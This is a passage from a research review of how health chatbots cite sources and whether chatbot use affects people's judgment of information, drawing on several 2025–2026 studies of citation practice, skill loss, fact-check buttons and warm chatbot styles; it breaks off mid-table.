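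But the same neurologists gave DeepSeek 4.8 for clear dates, a score that Charnock's instructions rule out for a text without clear sources. They may have scored whether the information seemed up to date. DISCERN scores from different studies are therefore a poor way to compare chatbots or track their progress. The gap between good content and weak sourcing is more believable within one study, where the same people rated all the answers.

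Two further comparisons from 2026 found a similar gap. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* generally rated five chatbots favourably for the accuracy and quality of their answers on shingles, but poorly for attributing claims to sources. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* gave ChatGPT a median of 62.6 out of 80 on the DISCERN quality scale, but only 1.6 out of 4 on a transparency checklist from the medical journal *JAMA*, which awards one point each for naming the author, citing sources, disclosing interests and giving dates.

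### How chatbots show sources in late 2026

ChatGPT doesn't attach sources to every health answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search the web when a question would benefit from current information, and answers that use a search "may include citations". Users can also start a search from the tools menu. Clicking a citation opens the page, and on a computer, pointing at it shows a preview. Some answers also have a Sources button that lists the cited pages and other relevant links.

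ChatGPT may answer a question about a common injury without searching the web, because the question may not seem to need current information. This could explain a result from Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. On 3 August 2026, they entered 11 popular searches about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist, such as "tfcc tear", into four chatbots. They used the ordinary websites without logging in and kept the default settings, which made web search available.

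| Chatbot | Answers with source links (of 11) | Answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11 | 0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 5 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4 |

Ying and colleagues archived the complete answers with their links, so their count doesn't have the gaps found in Biswas and Lin's conversation records. Their test was small and covered only one injury, and chatbots may run fewer searches for a bare phrase like "tfcc tear" than for a full question. Still, whether a patient got a source that day depended mostly on which chatbot they used.

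ChatGPT gave a link only once in its 11 answers, and the raters noticed no mistakes in them. Copilot gave links in five of its 11 answers and made mistakes in four. This sample is too small to show that links and accuracy are unrelated, but a reader who took links as a sign of accuracy would have preferred Copilot to ChatGPT.

None of the 44 answers, including Perplexity's, made clear when its information dated from, so all got the lowest DISCERN score on that item. ChatGPT 5.5's median DISCERN score was 35 out of 80, or about 2.2 per item, barely half of what Shah and colleagues gave the older ChatGPT-5. The difference probably comes from the questions and the raters, since the newer model is unlikely to be so much worse.

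Gemini gave no links in this test, but in the lung cancer comparison it had the highest transparency score of five chatbots, with a median of 2.8 out of 4. A chatbot's behavior on one subject is apparently a poor predictor of its behavior on another subject or in another version.

OpenAI has also tried making sources less visible. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the Sources button had sometimes moved from the foot of the answer into a three-dot menu. Users can still see the list of pages, but they have to know where to look and click twice.

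OpenAI relies on users to check citations. Its help page warns that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises people to open a source, confirm that it supports the answer and see when it was published or updated. This is good advice and covers the hardest of the four tests, but it is a lot to expect of someone reading about a new symptom on a phone.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The company's main recent change in this area gives the chatbot more context about the person asking. In July, it announced that adults in the United States could connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app. With permission, ChatGPT can now take account of someone's medicines, past test results and recent appointments. This could help with a problem found in the Oxford trial, where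 people left out details that mattered.

Connected records don't show where ChatGPT's medical claims come from, however. If ChatGPT warns a user that a new tablet may not suit them because of their kidney results, the user can check those results against their own records but still needs a source for the warning. OpenAI tells users to verify important information and talk to their doctor, but doesn't explain in the announcement how ChatGPT will show the medical evidence behind its answers. Search Engine Journal noticed the same omission in OpenAI's earlier post about improving health answers for free users.

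## A month-long study of whether AI help weakens unaided judgment

Better sources could help people judge a chatbot's answer while they read it and still leave them worse at judging information on their own. This lasting decline, or skill loss, is one of three things people may mean when they say that chatbots erode critical thinking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for skill loss by following 67 adults for four weeks. Participants had to tell real news from fake. Only a few of the items concerned health, so the results apply to health only by analogy.

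### What happened in a session

Participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, joined through Prolific and were 40 years old on average. They completed sessions at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. Each session lasted about 40 minutes and paid $8, with a $3 bonus for completing all three.

Each news item was a picture with a headline. One real item showed the wreckage of TWA Flight 800, which investigators had pieced together in a hangar. The fake items were all made with AI, and one showed a gathering of the World Economic Forum. Every session had the same three steps.

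1. Participants saw four items, two real and two fake. They judged each one alone and said how confident they were, from 0 to 100%.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item, and then judged each item again.
3. They judged four new items without the chatbot. In the second and third sessions, they also judged two items from the previous session.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. It searched Google for the headline and examined the picture for signs that it was AI-generated, such as odd hands or inconsistent lighting. It tried to change the minds of participants who had judged an item wrongly and agreed with those who had judged it correctly.

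Rani and colleagues started with 55 items and removed six that their system had classified wrongly. The chatbot therefore gave people few, if any, wrong answers to accept on the remaining 49, so the study can't measure over-reliance.

### Reasons without sources to open

The chatbot could describe what it had found, but participants couldn't inspect that material themselves. The chatbot was told in its instructions that the user could not look anything up or read its sources.

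In one conversation, a participant doubted a picture of people voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan because it included soldiers. The chatbot replied that outlets such as the *New York Times* had reported the vote, and that soldiers often guard polling stations in unstable places. The participant went from 60% confident that the item was fake to 100% confident, correctly, that it was real, but had to rely on the chatbot's account of what the *New York Times* had reported.

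Other conversations gave participants even less evidence. When one participant discussed the fake picture of the World Economic Forum, the chatbot explained who ran the forum and what it did, but never said whether the picture was real. The participant's confidence that the picture was fake still rose from 60% to 75%.

The chatbot's accuracy depended heavily on searching. In a small pilot test, it classified every item correctly with both the picture and the search results, but only about 43% with the picture alone. When participants later judged items without the chatbot, they lost its search results as well as its advice.

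### Better with help, worse without it

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, before and after the chatbot discussed them (average) | +21.3 |
| New items judged alone after using the chatbot, first session to last | −15.3 |
| The fake items among these | About −26 |
| The real items among these | About −3 (not significant) |
| Items judged alone before using the chatbot, first session to last | −6.8 (not significant) |

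The abstract reports a gain of 21% and a decline of 15.3%, but both figures are percentage points. For someone who had judged 60 of 100 items correctly, a gain of 21 points would mean 81 correct, while a relative gain of 21% would mean only about 73. MIT Media Lab's plain-language summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, confirms that the gain is in points. The paper's regression confirms that the decline is too, as it shows a loss of 7.7 points every two weeks.

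The gain was 22.4 points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third, so the chatbot remained useful throughout. The estimate of the decline is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, of about 7 to 24 points.

Rani and colleagues measured the decline from the end of the first session, when everyone had already used the chatbot once, to the end of the last. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* instead describes it as a decline from "before the study started". The last row of the table is the closest match to that description, and it shows a smaller fall that could be due to chance.

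Discernment also fell at the end of sessions, by about 29 points if calling an item real counts as accepting it. Participants accepted many more fakes and slightly fewer real items. A general increase in trust would normally have made them accept more of both, unless they were already accepting nearly all the real ones.

### What participants thought they had learned

In the first and last sessions, participants said whether they felt the chatbot had taught them to identify true and false information. Rani and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how their answers changed.

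| Pattern over the month | People (of 67) |
|---|---|
| Doubted the chatbot at first, then felt it was teaching them | 18 |
| Felt positive about learning from it throughout | 12 |
| Became more critical of it | 8 |
| Relied on their own judgment throughout | 15 |
| Became more passive and let it do the checking | 14 |

One of the 18 complained in the first session that the chatbot "didn't cite its sources". Four weeks later, the same person said the chatbot had taught them to compare many credible sources and to distrust a story that appeared on only one site. This is good advice and close to lateral reading.

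MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better while their performance declined. But the 15.3-point decline is an average for all 67 participants, so it doesn't show that the 18 who felt they were improving got worse. The groups also overlap. Rani and colleagues use the same participant's answers to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence, which suggests that the two were hard to separate. It's still reasonable to think that people's feeling of having learned is poor evidence that they did, since 30 people ended the study feeling positive about it and average scores didn't improve.

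### Whether the decline is skill loss

Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group that judged the same items over the same month without help. It is therefore impossible to know how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

The scores from the start of each session are the best available evidence about lasting ability, because by then participants had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot and weren't yet tired. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up in these scores, but their fall of 6.8 points wasn't statistically significant. With so few items per person, the margin of error is probably eight or nine points either way, so the study can't distinguish no lasting loss from one as large as the decline at the end of sessions.

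Fatigue could explain a decline that appears mainly at the end of a session. Conversations averaged nine turns per item, so people had typically completed about 36 turns before they judged the new items. They would have been tired in the first session too, but by the third they had probably also lost interest. Someone who stops looking closely at pictures and calls most of them real will miss fakes but still get the real ones right, which matches the results.

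The fakes may also have been harder in the last session. Rani and colleagues chose items at random, which should even out the difficulty if every session drew on the same pool, but they don't make clear whether it did. They also don't report checking that the items were equally hard in each session. Their analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items, and with only 49 items, a few unusually convincing fakes could affect the results considerably.

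Of the 105 people who started the study, 28 left early and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares the same 67 people at each point, so the decline can't have come from better participants leaving. But the 38 missing people might have changed differently, which makes the result harder to generalize.

The test may also have missed some of what people learned. Participants judged the final items from a headline and a picture, without the chatbot's search results. If they followed the spirit of the study and looked nothing up, anyone who had learned to compare sources could not do so. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers would have been at a disadvantage for the same reason, since they worked by leaving the page to check other sources.

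### Lack of practice or lack of means

If the decline is real, a lack of means of checking is a poor explanation for it, because those means didn't change. Participants had a headline and a picture at the end of both the first and last sessions. Changes in the people or in the items are likelier causes.

Lack of practice is a better explanation, though an imperfect one. The chatbot did the searching and much of the reasoning, so participants had less need to do either. But the three sessions took only two hours in total over the month, and in each one participants also had to judge at least eight items alone. So little time with the chatbot seems unlikely to have weakened an ability that people had built up over years of reading the news.

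A drop in effort seems more plausible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports this with an experiment that did have a control group. It gave 85 people AI help with reading-comprehension problems and then took the help away, while 83 others worked without AI throughout. Everyone did the last three problems alone, and people who had received help solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. Those who had received help also skipped more problems, which suggests that some had stopped trying. This is good evidence that AI help can hurt performance soon afterwards, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts.

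Participants may also have learned from the chatbot that odd details usually have innocent explanations, which would make them miss more fakes. In the conversation about Kyrgyzstan, someone noticed a suspicious detail and the chatbot correctly explained why it was innocent. This is speculation based on one conversation, but it would explain why accuracy fell only on fake items.

Rani and colleagues look for signs of growing dependence in the conversations. The share of participants' messages that signalled agreement rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, but the software counted words such as "yes" and "okay", which people also type to be polite or to move on. The paper also describes a decline in questioning, but the share of messages that asked questions was 15.6% in the first session, 19.9% in the second and 17.6% in the third, slightly higher than at the start.

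The type of conversation may matter. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details the person could verify, people did slightly worse on the items they were discussing but better on fake items they later judged alone (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the idea that practice matters, because the questions left more of the work to the person. However, the reported percentages imply that the analysis covered only 48 conversations, and Rani and colleagues examined many strategies, so at least one correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

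The study doesn't show that missing sources are harmless, either. If people had been able to open good sources and their unaided judgment had still fallen, that would be strong evidence against lack of means to check as the cause. These participants received only the chatbot's description of its sources, so they couldn't practise checking one. The chatbot prompted people to think about the source of a story in only about 19% of the analysed conversations. Lacking the means to check may therefore reduce practice, and this study can't separate the effects of the two. An experiment could do so by giving one group sources to open, another the same answers without sources, and a third no chatbot.

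### Why a survey can't show lost ability

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, studied a related question in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. The odds fell by roughly half with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

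Eighty-three workers said they didn't think critically because they trusted the AI, and 58 said they had difficulty inspecting its answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. But 114 compared answers with outside sources, and 23 examined sources that the AI had cited, including one who was checking advice about medical symptoms.

The survey doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. Participants reported what they did on particular occasions, not what they could do if they tried. Someone who doesn't think hard about an AI's summary of a routine meeting may still be able to analyze it critically. Participants also took the survey only once, so there are no earlier results to compare with.

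The association could also run in either direction. Confidence in AI may make people think less, or people may be confident in AI on tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation. They also found that some participants confused spending less effort on a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer.

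Self-reports can miss a decline in judgment because people rely partly on that same judgment to assess themselves. Someone who has become worse at spotting errors will also be less likely to realize they have missed some. Detecting the decline requires a test with known answers, repeated over time.

Other research on AI and thinking often measures something other than unaided judgment. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* describes a study of 54 young adults in which 83% of those who wrote an essay with a chatbot had trouble quoting from the essay minutes later. They may simply have remembered less of a text they hadn't fully written. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Undark that such findings were "so preliminary" but didn't surprise her. She wanted longer studies of more varied people.

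The closest medical evidence of skill loss comes from a study of doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Rani and colleagues cite it as showing that doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. Lost practice is a more believable explanation here than after three short sessions, because these doctors used AI in their real work. But the study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. Finding abnormal tissue on a screen is also a very different skill from judging a chatbot's advice about melatonin.

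### No long-term study of health judgment found

A brief search found no studies that repeatedly tested how well chatbot users judge health information on their own. One may exist, but it would be unusual. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers about 286 studies, of which 64.3% evaluated what chatbots wrote and only seven documented people's natural use of them. Studies in which people used a chatbot mostly measured opinions, intentions or performance on a short task.

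Ramesh and colleagues observed each person for only an hour, and they call for research that follows people with their own health problems over time. Someone with diabetes who uses a chatbot every week might learn which answers to doubt, or might stop checking them after months without an obvious mistake.

One trial came close by measuring what people knew about mental health. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. After a month, the chatbot group's mental health literacy score had risen by 0.16 points and the waiting-list group's by 0.11. Without the waiting-list group, researchers would have credited the chatbots with the whole improvement. Researchers studying skill loss without a control group could likewise blame a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway.

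The trial suggests that using a chatbot needn't make people less knowledgeable about health, at least over a month. But knowing more about depression is different from being able to tell whether a new claim about its treatment is true.

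## Whether people judge better when given the means to check

Even if chatbots do no lasting damage to people's judgment, someone reading a doubtful answer still needs a way to check it on the spot. Two experiments from 2026 provided this. In one, a health chatbot told all participants something false, and some of them had a button for checking it. In the other, participants could search the web as much as they liked while a chatbot answered general-knowledge questions, half of them incorrectly.

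Neither experiment compares people who can check a mixture of right and wrong answers with people who can't. The experiment with the button included no right answers, and everyone in the other experiment had web access.

### A health assistant that gave false advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant called Aida. Each person chose a question from a list, and Aida's reply included false health claims. Some were absurd, such as the claim, reported by McVerry, that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

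A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), gives more details of the set-up. The conversation followed a fixed script, and the false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. Half the design concerned Aida's manner. Unlike the plain version, the chatty one greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

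The other half concerned checking.

| Group | What people could do about Aida's claims |
|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing |
| Cue only | See a small sign, but not check anything |
| Compulsory check | Press a button to check before going on |
| Optional check | Press the button or skip it |

Liao and Sundar combined two versions of Aida with four kinds of aid to make eight groups of about 60 people each. They registered the design in advance and assigned each person to one group. Afterwards, people rated how credible the information was, how much they trusted Aida and how human or machine-like it seemed.

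### Why the chatty version was more believable

People trusted the chatty Aida more, although both versions gave them false information. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. This assumption makes people a little wary of personal advice from any machine. People were less inclined to see Aida as a cold machine when it chatted, and those who saw it as less machine-like trusted it more.

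Another assumption, the positive machine heuristic, is that machines are more accurate and objective than people. According to Век, the chatty style didn't strengthen this assumption. Aida seemed less robotic when it used that style, but not better informed.

The negative machine heuristic was a poor reason to doubt Aida's claim about ginger, because a speaker's warmth, or lack of it, doesn't show whether a claim about chemotherapy is right. But the heuristic did give people some reason for caution, and the small talk weakened it without giving them a better one.

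In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the rise in trust to a different shortcut, social presence, which is the feeling of being with another person. The journal abstract doesn't mention it. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot that feels like another person will probably also feel less mechanical. But the experiment varied Aida's manner and not people's beliefs about machines, so it is much better evidence that chattiness raised trust than of how it did so.

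It also can't show which part of the chatty style mattered. A health chatbot could drop the greetings and the typing effect with little loss to users, but without its memory of earlier messages it would give worse advice, because it would lack details such as which medicines someone takes.

### The check worked for people who used it

The cue alone made almost no difference. People who saw it trusted Aida about as much as people with no aid at all.

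Reports disagree about what the cue was. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Век describes a "check this information" button that didn't work, and a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *Yapay zekanın samimi tavrı tehlikeli olabilir! Yanlış sağlık bilgilerine güveni artırıyor* (2026), also mentions an offer to check. The difference matters because a warning encourages people to doubt the information, while a sign that they can check it might make them think somebody already has. Under either description, nobody in this group could check the information.

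People who did check rated the information as much less credible, and this was associated with lower trust in Aida. The check followed the usual steps of human fact-checking and let people see whether evidence supported what Aida had told them.

In the conference abstract, Liao and Sundar add that checking weakened the positive machine heuristic. Aida's small talk had made it seem less like a cold machine. If the abstract is right, the check left that effect in place and gave people a separate reason to doubt Aida, by showing that a machine can be inaccurate.

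When the check was optional, 61 of the 122 people (50%) used it, and the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 59%. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only 19% of chatbot users said they had cross-checked a chatbot's health information. The difference isn't surprising, because pressing a button beside a claim is much easier than finding another source. People who have agreed to test a new product may also be more likely to try its features.

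### What the compulsory check settles

People who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical from the start. In that case they would have believed Aida less even if the check had done nothing. The compulsory group is meant to address this problem, because it includes people who would have skipped the check.

Suppose people rate Aida's claims from 1 to 7. Half of them are sceptics who would give a 3, and the other half are more trusting and would give a 5. (These numbers are invented.)

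| Average rating | If the check does nothing and only sceptics press it | If the check lowers ratings by 1 point and sceptics are no likelier to press it |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4 | 4 |
| Optional check, pressed | 3 | 3 |
| Optional check, skipped | 5 | 4 |
| Compulsory check | 4 | 3 |

People who chose to press the button give the same average rating in both cases. The compulsory group rates the claims lower than the group with no aid does, but only in the second case.

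In their abstract, Liao and Sundar report lower credibility among people who used the check, but they do not separate those who were required to use it from those who chose to. The group required to check had roughly 120 members and only 61 others pressed the button, so that group must have made up about two-thirds of the people who used the check. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, and it is reasonable to conclude that making people check a false health claim makes them believe it less.

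The compulsory check can't show whether people got better at telling true answers from false ones, because all the answers were false. A button that returned "no evidence for this" whatever Aida claimed would have worked just as well. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that they tested checking only when the AI was wrong.

The fall in trust could do harm as well as good, for the same reason. Someone who has just learned that Aida was wrong about ginger may doubt its next answer, even if that answer correctly tells them to call an ambulance. Repeating the experiment with true claims in half the conversations would show whether this happens. If the check works, belief in the true claims should hold steady or rise.

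A compulsory check may also become less effective with repeated use. These participants asked one question, but someone who has to press a button after every reply in a long conversation about a bad back may soon press it without reading the result, as many people do with cookie notices.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did include right answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, none of them about health, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot's answer was right for three of the questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three.

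| Question | Correct answer | The chatbot's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | The Champawat tigress | The Anopheles mosquito |
| Which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil? | Colombia | Venezuela |

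The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. About half the participants got a neutral version. The rest got a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to continue the conversation. The warm chatbot's answers were rewritten from the neutral ones, so the facts and links were the same.

People could check in any way they liked, including by sending the chatbot more messages, pressing a button that opened Google's results for the question, or using another chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. Participants also got a bonus of ten pence a question for accuracy.

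### How often people accepted right and wrong answers

The regression models that Yazan and colleagues report can be used to estimate rough rates, averaged over people and questions.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the chatbot's answer | About two-thirds | A little under half |
| Chose the correct answer | About two-thirds | Between a quarter and a third |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The odds that they accepted an answer were about three times as high when it was right. But they accepted right answers only around 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, even though they could easily search Google. They often accepted wrong answers, and they also rejected about a third of the right ones.

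When the chatbot was wrong, people did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. About a quarter rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then chose a different wrong one. Similarly, someone could rightly doubt a dose from a chatbot and still be no safer because they then took an equally wrong one from a forum.

Yazan and colleagues correctly conclude that web access doesn't eliminate either kind of error. It may still have reduced both, but the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it, because no group used the chatbot without web access.

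### Who checked

Most people opened ordinary web pages, meaning pages other than chatbots and AI summaries, either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63 people). The other 54 did so for some of the questions. Of the 63 who never opened an ordinary web page, 55 also used no AI source other than the chatbot they had been given.

This differs from how people described themselves. When asked at the end how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with an AI tool, but more people seem to think they check selectively than actually do so.

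People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. This suggests that the answers contained few signs of which ones needed checking, as we would expect if readers lacked the means to check. Yazan and colleagues had made sure that the wrong answers had working links and the same tidy structure as the right ones.

People rarely used those links. Only 1% of visits to ordinary web pages, or about 20 out of 2,000 by the reported averages, were to pages the chatbot had cited. Like Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers, people who wanted to check preferred to run their own search, but they may have done so only because there was a search button beside the chatbot.

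Trust in chatbots best predicted who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open web pages or other AI tools, and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the study, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, the people who had checked had caught the chatbot making mistakes, which could have lowered their trust. This may explain some of the association, but probably not all of it, because people were so consistent from one question to the next in whether they checked.

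The true rate of checking is probably lower. Most people who started the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

### What went with a correct answer

The regression models also show which habits and attitudes went with a correct answer. In the table, a figure above 1 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a habit or attitude (a typical difference between people) had higher odds of being correct. A figure below 1 means that they had lower odds.

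| More of this | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Other AI sources opened | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Ordinary web pages opened | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) |

People who trusted chatbots accepted more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. This helped their judgment when the chatbot was right but hurt it when the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out across all six questions.

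Feeling familiar with a topic worked in the same way, which is a little worrying for health. Someone who has had migraines for years may feel well placed to judge an answer about them, but in this experiment people who felt they knew the subject were more likely to go along with a wrong answer. (Few felt they knew much about any of these questions, however, so this may not hold for people with real experience.)

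Doubting the chatbot had the largest associations in the table. Across all the questions, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were slightly less accurate, because they rejected so many of its correct answers. But they gave this rating after answering, so some probably called a question hard because they had found a web page that disagreed with the chatbot.

### Why more web pages didn't mean more correct answers

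The number of ordinary web pages people opened had almost no association with their accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This gives little support to the idea that telling people to look things up would solve the problem.

The questions explain much of it, however. Yazan and colleagues needed questions that a current chatbot could get wrong, but they found that chatbots now answer most ordinary ones correctly. So they wrote five of the six themselves, on subjects where sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. For instance, Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries puts Venezuela above Colombia for plants, so anyone who checked there would have found support for the chatbot's wrong answer.

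The marking is debatable for the question people found hardest, which asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer is 2009, in France, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that Estonia would be correct if the question were worded slightly differently. Some people may have read about both countries and made a defensible choice.

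Many health questions are easier to check than this. A search for whether ginger cures cancer will quickly turn up a cancer charity's page explaining why it doesn't. Other questions are just as hard, such as whether a supplement helps with joint pain, where trials conflict and sellers have written many of the pages.

Counting pages is also a crude measure of checking. People who find a clear answer on the first page open fewer pages than people who are lost, and that difference alone could hide a real benefit from checking.

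Evidence from other studies is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online were 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. They also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues with medical questions, in which people who searched the web agreed less blindly with an AI and gave more accurate answers, but people with the AI did worse overall than people without it.

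### Asking a second AI

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as an alternative to web search, but their results give two reasons for caution.

The association was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, opening other AI sources made no detectable difference. A second AI may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people who doubted a right answer to accept it. That is useful, but most people want a check to catch wrong answers. On these questions, different AI tools tended to make the same mistakes because they drew on the same conflicting sources.

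The association also came from differences between people. Those who generally used more AI sources got more questions right, but the same person did no better on questions where they used more of them than usual. If the second AI were doing the work, accuracy should have risen on those questions. Perhaps people who think of asking a second AI are also better at this kind of task. (Or perhaps they asked more AI tools when a question was hard, which would hide any benefit.)

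The same person tended to give slightly better answers after sending further messages to the original chatbot. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that asking "are you sure?" adds nothing, because Yazan and colleagues had deliberately picked wrong first answers from a chatbot that could also produce right ones. When people asked again, the chatbot ran live with web search and could correct itself. In ordinary use, nobody has selected the first answer for being wrong, so a second attempt has fewer errors to correct.

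### Chatbot literacy

Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy by asking people how well they understood seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt". When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly. Literacy made no clear difference when the chatbot was right.

Literate people didn't check more often, and they weren't clearly less likely to accept a wrong answer. But when they did reject one, they seemed better at finding the correct answer. Yazan and colleagues think literate people may have been better at weighing up what they found.

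This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that teaching people the terms would help. Knowing what a token is seems unlikely to help anyone decide between dolphins and elephants. People who know such terms may read more widely or have more practice with search. People also rated their own knowledge, and a test of that knowledge might give a different result.

### Warm chatbots and wrong answers

Both experiments found that people were more willing to believe a friendlier chatbot. Yazan and colleagues could tell whether this applied to true claims as well, but Liao and Sundar couldn't, because Aida made none.

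| Answers | Odds of accepting the warm chatbot's answer, relative to the neutral one | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
| Wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| All | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.077 |

(The odds and intervals here come from the coefficients and standard errors in the paper.)

Warmth may have made people somewhat more likely to accept any answer, as trust did, although the effect for all answers together could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, and they think uncertainty makes people give a warm chatbot the benefit of the doubt. But the effect for right answers was nearly the same size and just missed the usual threshold for significance, so a general effect is the simpler reading. Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

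Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions. Four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. But people leave many things out of a short written answer, so not mentioning the chatbot's manner is weak evidence that they didn't notice it.

The two versions may also have been too similar to show much of an effect. People rated the warm chatbot 5.7 and the neutral one 4.8 on a seven-point scale of warmth. People already find ordinary chatbots fairly friendly, so for health information it might be more useful to compare the warm chatbot with something much drier, like a leaflet.

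### Over-reliance or a lack of means

For the 55 people who consulted only the chatbot, over-reliance better describes what happened when they accepted a wrong answer. They had a search button on the page, time to use it and a small reward for being right. Better sources would not have helped them unless something had made them look. The same seems true of the half of Aida's users who skipped an optional check, though the evidence is a single question.

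"Over-reliance" implies carelessness, so it doesn't describe the 82 people who opened web pages for every question, as careful people should. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that people may try to verify an answer and still miss the error, and that most studies record only whether people relied on the answer in the end. Some of these 82 will have tried and failed, because they had the whole web but no good way to decide between a page that named Colombia and one that named Venezuela.

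With Aida's check, people pressed a button to see whether there was evidence for the claim, whereas with a web search they had to find and weigh the evidence themselves. This is probably the main reason checking lowered belief in one experiment and made so little difference in the other, although the subjects and measures also differed.

However, a ready-made check can discourage critical thinking. Someone who stops believing in ginger because a fact-check page contradicts Aida has reached a better conclusion, but may only have trusted the page instead of the chatbot. If the page were wrong, they might follow it just as readily. To test this, researchers could make the check give a wrong verdict now and then, and let people open the evidence behind it. People who judge the evidence should catch some of the mistakes.

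## How the display of sources affects critical thinking

Aida's fact-check button gave people a verdict, but chatbots more often display their sources and let users judge for themselves, so where those sources appear on the screen may matter. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested this with 372 people who wrote short essays on public policy with a chatbot's help. The essay questions were whether the US government should provide universal health care, whether it should regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, and whether doctors should be allowed to make inheritable changes to human genes. None of the questions involved personal health advice, so the results apply to such advice only by analogy.

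### Four layouts for the same sources

The chatbot searched the web and put numbered citations in its replies. Everyone could see each source's title, website and a short extract, and only the position of these details differed.

| Layout | Where the details appeared | Visible without doing anything | Close to the claim |
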